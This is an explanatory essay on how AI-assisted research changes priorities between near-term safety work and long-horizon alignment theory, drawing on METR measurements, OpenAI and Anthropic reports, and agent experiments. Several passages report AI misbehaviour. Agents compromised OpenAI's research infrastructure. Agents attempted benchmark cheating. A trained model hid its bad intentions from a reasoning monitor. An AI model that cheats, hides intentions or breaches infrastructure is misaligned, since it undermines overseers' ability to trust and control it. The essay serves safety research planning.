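# How faster, AI-assisted research changes the balance between near-term work and long-horizon AI safety agendas

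## The choice and why faster research changes it

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, and anyone planning it could assume it would move at the pace of human research. Now, at the leading AI companies, AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) write code, run experiments and complete some research tasks from start to finish. They do this both in research that makes AI more powerful and in research that makes it safer. So anyone planning safety research has to guess how fast each kind of research will go in two or five years, and decide which safety work people should do now.

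Suppose a small safety institute has money for one new programme. Half of its staff want to spend a year building software to monitor today's AI agents. It would read the reasoning an agent writes out as it works and alert a person when the agent plans something its users have forbidden. The other half want to develop a mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have a goal, which they hope engineers could one day use to check what goals an AI system actually has. They think this would take human researchers about twenty years. Ten years ago, the director's choice would have depended mostly on patience and taste. Now the director must also ask whether twenty years are available and whether the theory would still take that long.

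### Two balances

Capability research lets AI systems do more, or do it more efficiently, for example through a training method that produces an equally good model with half the computing power. Alignment research, the main part of technical safety research, is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One well-known result is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.

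Near-term safety work is research that should pay off on current or next-generation models within months or a couple of years, like the institute's monitor. A long-horizon agenda is a research programme that human researchers alone would need many years to make useful. The standard example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals, decisions and agency are, and the twenty-year theory belongs to it. The definition specifies "human researchers alone" because AI may change how long such an agenda takes.

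"The balance" of AI research may mean the balance between capability and safety research, or between near-term and long-horizon work within safety. Either can change without the other. For example, a company could triple its safety budget and spend all of it on monitors, without advancing long-horizon work such as the theory of goals.

The laboratories (the companies that build the most capable AI systems) face both balances. They balance capability against safety partly through how they allocate computing power. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how agents have changed the company's work, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks while staff tightened the controls. In August it restricted its Astra model further.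 The computing power going to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Restricting one line of capability work therefore frees computing power that does not necessarily go to safety.

Researchers lack a satisfactory theory of generalization (how a trained system will behave in situations unlike its training). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says he thinks they are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, testing alignment techniques by experiment is therefore arguably more important than the techniques themselves. This view favours near-term safety work, on the bet that AI will help with the theory later.

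An independent institute that does no capability research only has to choose how to divide its effort between near-term and long-horizon safety work, though the laboratories' choices largely determine how much time it has. Funders can shift both this balance and the one between capability and safety research. A foundation might buy computing power so that outside safety researchers can run as many agents as a company team does, or it might pay three theorists for ten years. An individual researcher weighs capability against safety when choosing an employer, and near-term against long-horizon work when choosing a problem. Choosing a problem can commit a person for longer than it seems. Someone who begins a four-year doctorate in agent foundations now will finish it well after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

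### Less time, faster work

A speed-up is the number of times faster a field or project advances with AI than without it. Its effect on the institute's choice depends on which research speeds up. Suppose that, without AI, capability researchers would take ten years to build systems so powerful that engineers would need the theory of goals to make them safe, and theorists would take twenty years to finish that theory. Let *c* be the speed-up of capability research and *s* the speed-up of the theory. The institute then has 10/*c* years, and the theory takes 20/*s* years. The theorists finish in time only if 20/*s* is no more than 10/*c*, which means that *s* must be at least twice *c*.

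| Speed-up of capability research (*c*) | Speed-up of the theory (*s*) | Years left | Share of the theory finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 100% |

The one-year monitor is ready in every row, even if AI does nothing to speed it up, which is the case for quick results when time is short. But in the last row the theorists also finish, in two and a half years, so a programme that once looked hopeless becomes worth starting. If AI speeds up all research equally, the theorists get half their work done, just as they would have without AI. The case for the theory therefore depends on the ratio of *s* to *c*, not on whether AI makes everything faster.

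A rough figure for *c* comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. It estimated that one laboratory, Anthropic, was improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If that rate held across the field, the ten years would shrink to a little over five, with a range of about three and a half to seven. But the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer aims. The 1.9 figure is therefore no guide to *s*, because developing a theory of goals is among the vaguest aims in research.

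In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries most about the case in the table's second row, where capability research is fast and theory moves at the human pace. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps people build still more capable AI. In the other, safe access to more capable AI helps people handle the next systems safely. If the capability loop takes off while safety still depends on slow and scarce human labour, people will probably run out of time, unless the safety problem is small or developers hold back a great deal.

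The arithmetic gives an unfinished theory no value, but Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI alignment, argues that AI systems could continue an incomplete agenda. The arithmetic also assumes constant speed-ups. If AI made theory work twenty times faster only in the final year, that year would cover the whole programme, and the director might reasonably question whether the earlier years of human work had been needed.

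### Having AI do the alignment research

If the danger is that safety research stays at the human pace, an obvious remedy is to automate it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a smaller target than a full solution to the alignment problem. His target, which he called a minimum viable product (MVP) for alignment, was an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, but it could work faster than people and try many ideas in parallel while people picked out the good ones. The proposal assumes that judging a research idea is easier than having one. Critics soon disputed this, since an idea can look right to a reviewer and still be wrong.

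Another weakness Leike named is that an AI system that speeds up alignment research would closely resemble one that speeds up capability research even more, because the daily work of the two fields is so similar. Leike answered that companies would probably automate machine-learning research anyway once their models were good enough, in which case building the alignment version would not change the overall pace. That may be right about the pace, but alignment researchers would still need a large share of the automated labour when it arrives.

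Carlsmith adopts the term but sets a higher bar, requiring AI that safely performs all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Humans may still supervise and judge the work. People could try to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, entirely by themselves, or they could first build the MVP and continue with its help. The argument for the second route is that building the MVP is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, and would then have more help with the rest. The MVP might also be within human reach even if the superintelligence is not.

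This is a good argument about which route is possible in principle, but it does not establish that there is enough time to take it. Carlsmith grants that people might build an alignment MVP and still give it too little time, computing power or money. The argument also does not imply that all alignment research is equally easy to automate. Carlsmith is more hopeful about work that experiments or formal proofs can check, and wants AI to do a great deal of it, partly to prepare for automating conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking it through. The institute's theory would include both kinds of work, since a computer can check a proof about goals, but people would have to judge whether the proof uses the right definition of "goal".

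OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist at the time. The team was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It would develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the models, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. The company gave itself four years, until mid-2027, and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, but did not keep that promise. The introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from that July, describes the intended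 system as a "trustworthy" alignment researcher, and much of the difficulty is in making it trustworthy.

### OpenAI's goal for March 2028

By late 2025, OpenAI's headline target was an automated AI researcher, and the name didn't mention alignment. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported on a livestream in which OpenAI's chief executive gave dates of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and 2028 for a "legitimate AI researcher". OpenAI rightly points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher, but that doesn't determine how many of its hours the company would spend on alignment.

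OpenAI has worded its 2028 goal in different ways. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems working with staff might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research. OpenAI could do that without a system that runs whole projects alone. In September it returned to the more ambitious version, reporting "strong progress" towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that would choose what to investigate and run the experiments with less human supervision.

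OpenAI also declared in September that it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still depended on that direction. More than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

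Another OpenAI report, summarised by The Rundown AI in November, gives success rates for agents working without human help. Between March and October, these rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during that period, so better task selection may explain part of the rise. An agent that fails at or needs help with about two thirds of its day-long tasks is still some way from choosing its own research questions. But its success rate on those tasks more than doubled in seven months, and as of December 2026, fifteen months remain.

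The date could also slip because people choose to slow down. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build the automated researcher and use it on alignment, but he believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. The institute would do best to treat March 2028 as a serious possibility while also planning for other dates.

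### The order of the decisions

The director has to settle the matter in steps, because most of the answers depend on others. It makes sense to begin with what AI research agents have achieved, and then to ask which kinds of research they will speed up early, because the ratio of *s* to *c* depends on that. With a rough estimate of the ratio, the director can sort projects into those that people should do now and those that can wait for better AI. The sorting will differ across timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will fully automate AI research. Nobody knows which timeline is right, so the institute needs a mix of projects that does tolerably well on several.

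Whoever controls AI labour must also divide it between capability and safety research. If the theory programme continues, its staff should write up their work in a form that AI systems could continue, and somebody must be able to check what those systems produce. The programme's funding also needs protection, because something more urgent will always compete for the money, whether the programme takes twenty years or three.

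## What AI research agents have achieved so far

AI agents have done best at research whose results a computer can score. On one such alignment problem, nine agents beat two researchers by a wide margin in five days. Agents that spent six days on open research questions did much worse, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the agents' papers. Many forecasts of AI progress start from broader measures of what agents can do.

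### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, the evaluator behind the 1.9 estimate, is best known for measuring models' time horizons. It collects tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The model itself may need far less time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the leader in January 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish around half of the software tasks that would take an engineer about five hours.

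In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and on METR's coding and optimization tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

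METR gets the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve puts the model's chance of finishing it at

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, whatever *b* is. The chance rises to 80 percent for tasks a quarter as long as the horizon if *b* is 1, and a sixteenth as long if *b* is 0.5. With these illustrative values, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 80 percent reliable on tasks of nearly seven hours in the first case and less than two in the second. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much work a researcher can leave an agent to do unchecked.

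The curve also depends on the assumption that every tenfold increase in task length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This probably made some of the early growth in time horizons easier, but the leading models now have horizons well beyond 30 minutes.

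The human times are another weakness. METR had few human attempts to average for some tasks, and had to guess for others because nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The doubling time could still be biased if METR had stronger people try the harder tasks, which only METR has the data to check. For now, a planner can rely on the trend more than on any single horizon.

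Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only METR's tasks, and real research is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. The ratios are rough, though it would take a very large error to close the gap. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from a general capability index, and acknowledges objections that this may be the wrong index and that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible.

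OpenAI's figures also vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking on a training run but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training. Both are technical work at the same company, with the same agents available. The institute's director should expect differences at least as large between building a monitor and developing a theory.

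### How much of a laboratory's research agents lead

Time horizons measure what models can do in tests, while Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers the work agents do in practice. The company estimated that its AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

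IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's part in its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude examined how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the AI's part in it on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At the level just below AL5, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work at Anthropic reached AL5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

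Claude's grading of Claude is an obvious weakness, and Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to check the figures. If the grader is lenient, it was presumably lenient about February too, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact level. A harder problem is that the share can rise without any research getting faster. If agents began running thousands of small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, they would lead a larger share of the research while the older work continued at the same pace. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that all measures of the fraction of work AI does fail to account for how AI changes the work a company takes on.

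Faster staff work also doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because researchers need computing power for their experiments too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's spring 2026 estimate that doubling its overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold gain in productivity, about ten times the gain it had seen. Redwood Research guesses that making researchers five times faster would be enough. Because these expert guesses differ by a factor of eight, nobody can derive a value for *c* from a share like 26 percent.

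*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR's interval for this overall conclusion ran from about 1.3 to 3, wider than the interval around an underlying estimate of 1.9. That estimate was about 1.7 before counting Anthropic's unreleased models, which the public cannot examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the case on trust. It also discloses that much of this evidence allowed several readings.

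Progress has already doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the strongest version of some economists' view that such a shortage would cancel out most of the benefit of extra AI labour, though it could still limit progress later. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company expects overall progress to rise less than either.

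All of this bears on *c*, but the general measures provide almost no evidence about *s*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes new metrics partly because benchmarks may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The best available evidence on safety research comes from experiments in which agents attempted it.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now by using a weak AI model as the supervisor, which they call weak-to-strong supervision. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the researcher must find a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms the weak one. In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of AI agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

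Their main task was to read two chatbot answers and pick the one that people had preferred. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the student had four billion. Their score, the "performance gap recovered" or PGR, is

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Say the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 75 percent has recovered three quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the bad labels cost it nothing.

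Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days. Each had an isolated workspace and access to a shared forum for findings, the other agents' code, and a server that returned a PGR for submitted predictions. Wen and colleagues did not tell the agents what order to work in. The agents thought of methods, tried them in small experiments, and tested the ones that worked more extensively. After 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 ($22 per agent-hour), the best method had a PGR of 0.97.

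One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each type of example and combines the teacher's label with the student's initial prediction accordingly. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its improved predictions are used for a second round of correction. A good statistician would recognise this approach, but other methods were stranger, and several succeeded in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers could still understand all of the methods, and understanding and checking one took far less time than inventing it would have.

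The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers tuned other people's methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours to work. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which leads to methods that suit that particular test, partly by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become practice data. Later tests on other data are better evidence of what the agents had found.

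A small amount of human guidance made a large difference. Each agent began with its own deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or changing how much weight each training example carried. Without these suggestions, a second team of nine soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. That team still finished at almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but its score was below 0.7. More detailed guidance made results worse. In earlier trials, the agents did badly when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or when they started from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas seemed sound but failed in practice, and agents committed to them were slow to move on.

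To see whether the methods worked beyond chat, Wen and colleagues tested two of them on judging whether maths answers and code were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

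In the last test, Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Anthropic's own training infrastructure, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The method depends on the student having a usable opinion before training, and on the company's data that signal was too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked the model for its opinion in too crude a way, and they tried only this one method, so the result does not rule out that the agents' ideas could help a working laboratory. But it is the study's only test at production scale, and the agents' ideas have shown no practical gain so far. Anthropic warned against taking the experiment as evidence that its models were "general-purpose alignment scientists", since the team had picked a problem with a single, objective score.

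### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026 two members of the same group took part in a broader attempt, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten ways models misbehave, including sycophancy (going along with a user's false belief), deception, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure they chose a small, freely available model prone to it and three to five public benchmarks.

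Each run began with four agents surveying the published research. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of all results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It describes the best candidate in a short paper, before it knows any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects the method if it uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers.
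4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result and the code for the others to use.

The score rewards agents for methods that work on every benchmark. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. They then take the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 40 percent with an ordinary average, but it scores zero with the geometric mean.

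The agents improved the score on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended audits, where another AI system invents situations to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better in nearly every case. These checks make the August results much more convincing than the 0.97 result. The gains seem to have carried over because the agents used a variety of benchmarks, since agents that optimized only one produced nothing that carried over. A monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' attempts, but none of the reported methods came from those attempts.

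The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the best methods closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. The methods may also have made the models less capable. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or instruction-following, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 points or more in five cases. A laboratory would want to know whether these losses are real before using any of the methods.

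For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An hour of agent work cost about $4 in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

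Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents saw their scores and revised their methods repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of 150 noisy measurements usually overstates how good that method is. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether agents have better ideas than people. It does show that agents can test ideas faster and more cheaply than any human team could, which may matter more to a funder than whose ideas are better.

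A second comparison is fairer because agents did the work on both sides. In 30 new runs, each team of agents started from one of the human ideas, implemented it faithfully, and could then develop or abandon it. Another 30 runs started without a human idea. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, which is surprising because distinct starting points had mattered so much in the spring experiment. One possible reason is that the newer agents had a literature survey and a leaderboard. They also had little need for variety on these problems, since the breadth of their search was unrelated to their scores.

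The agents still relied on human ideas. All 60 runs began with a survey of published methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed a single earlier paper, and on power-seeking, 95 percent used one well-known family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues left out the literature survey in one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though a single run is weak evidence. The agents were very good at finding, combining and tuning what a research community had spent years working out. A young field such as agent foundations has far less of this work for agents to draw on.

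The spring experiment left open whether any of this works on a commercial model. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could change the model only by writing training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the early version to 65 percent on an alignment audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet's best data set had about 2,400 examples, while published recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands.

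That is the closest anyone has come to the plan of having each generation of AI align the next, and it is much more encouraging than the half-point gain of the spring. There are two reasons for caution. Sonnet was optimizing the same kind of audit that produced the final score, whereas the audit in the main experiment was a fresh test. The two models were also only two points apart (156 and 158) on the capability index that Chen and colleagues used, so the test doesn't show whether a much weaker supervisor could do the same. Chen and colleagues also worry about pace. Their loop was quick because training took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and progress on those could fall behind progress in capabilities, where feedback comes sooner.

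### Research questions without a score

Most research questions have no benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test agents on questions of this kind whose answers were not yet online, so they found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

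An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question, with $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPU experiments, and full web access. The time limit was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues extended it to six when both agents submitted drafts that the agents themselves rated as not good enough. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

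The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Humans helped only by repairing the agent software, giving the agents an extra day, and asking them to rewrite the papers more clearly.

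The agents lacked judgement about the research itself. They started with hypotheses close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after quick tests on small data sets that they had put together by hand or generated. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned their studies. One human reviewer was especially critical of the leap from a handful of failed signals to the conclusion that no useful signal existed.

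Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They found a few minor results interesting, but the scores were not close to the acceptance threshold. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in that company's own agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred, so the problem was not specific to one model or setup.

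Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that outdid 28 safety researchers' ideas in the August experiment, so the model was not simply too weak for research. In that experiment, five agents shared a leaderboard and could try a new method every hour or so, and they could see from the scores which methods deserved more work. On the open questions, a single agent had to decide whether a failed test meant a bad idea or a bad test, and it usually blamed the idea. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast in results is hard to explain without the score.

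Newer models have improved at this kind of work, though it is hard to tell how fast. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at the task, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to grade every result by hand, and Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time for each paper.

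Both tasks are similar to the work the institute has in mind. Its monitor would need good evaluations, and models are now close to being able to design them. Its theory of goals depends on people telling good philosophical arguments from bad ones, and agents still lag at this. The results give the director more reason to expect early help with the monitor than with the theory, but neither provides a value for *s*.

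## Judging which research AI will speed up first

Agents did well where a computer could score their results and badly where experts had to judge them, so AI will probably first speed up research whose results are easy to judge. Developers can use any reliable way of judging results to train a model. Even without training, they can try different tools and instructions and keep the ones that lead to better results. To use this rule, the director has to know how people judge each kind of work and how much of a project it takes up.

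### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" work mainly by whether some clear measure has improved. Capability researchers have many such measures, including how well a model predicts internet text. Alignment researchers have a few, such as the weak-to-strong score on which Wen and colleagues' agents beat two people.

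In "normal science", researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running, what its results mean and what to try next. Experts in physics and biology still agree on a great deal, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments that keep correcting their ideas and formal methods that let them check each other's mathematics. He thinks fields with less of these are weaker. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

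Carlsmith counts much of today's alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to write out bad intentions, and it kept cheating but hid them. (The institute's monitor, which reads an agent's written reasoning, would be vulnerable to this.) Alignment researchers can inspect everything inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed, often with less computing power than capability researchers need. Carlsmith therefore expects their work to be about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology.

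In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements can last for centuries. In alignment, he includes attempts to define agency, accounts of how AI could become dangerous, and safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He worries most about automating conceptual research, but he is not certain it will be automated last, because conceptual researchers don't have to wait for experiments and he already finds leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

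The categories depend on how people can test an idea, not on how much thought it took. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A question can also move between categories. Whether an AI system might deceive its trainers was a purely theoretical question until models became capable enough for researchers to run experiments on it.

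A commenter on the essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had looked up how fast nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The researchers behind the lower figure had apparently timed how fast the chemical left the gap between two cells and assumed that reabsorption was removing it, but the commenter thought it was drifting away. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two figures, so to explain the difference, somebody has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what the researchers think it is.

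Carlsmith agreed that science is full of such thinking, but replied that his categories are about evaluation. Once a person or an AI system suggests that the chemical drifts away, an experiment can test the suggestion. The commenter answered that this only works for suggestions somebody makes. If an AI reviewer says a paper is missing an idea, a person can usually check whether the idea matters, but nobody can check the reviewer's finding that nothing is missing. Carlsmith saw little difference between this and capability research, where people can test the model designs an AI system proposes but also have to get its best ideas out of it. The commenter roughly accepted this.

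The commenter's point fits the agents that worked on open research questions, which tended to blame an idea when the test could have been at fault. This is a reason to expect AI to speed up normal science more slowly than the scored experiments suggest, in both capability and safety research, but not a reason to expect it to speed up conceptual research any sooner.

### Wehner's seven factors

Jan Wehner, who writes on AI safety, tried to estimate which areas of AI research would be the first to advance ten times as fast as they do today. Wehner scored five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed the area up more easily. An area's total is the weighted average of its seven scores.

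| What makes an area easier to speed up | Weight | Alignment theory | AI control | Average of safety areas | Average of capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 6.25 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 6.06 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 4.38 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
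| Short of labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 8.12 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 1.88 | 4.62 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| **Total** | 8.6 | **4.04** | **5.78** | **5.21** | **6.45** |

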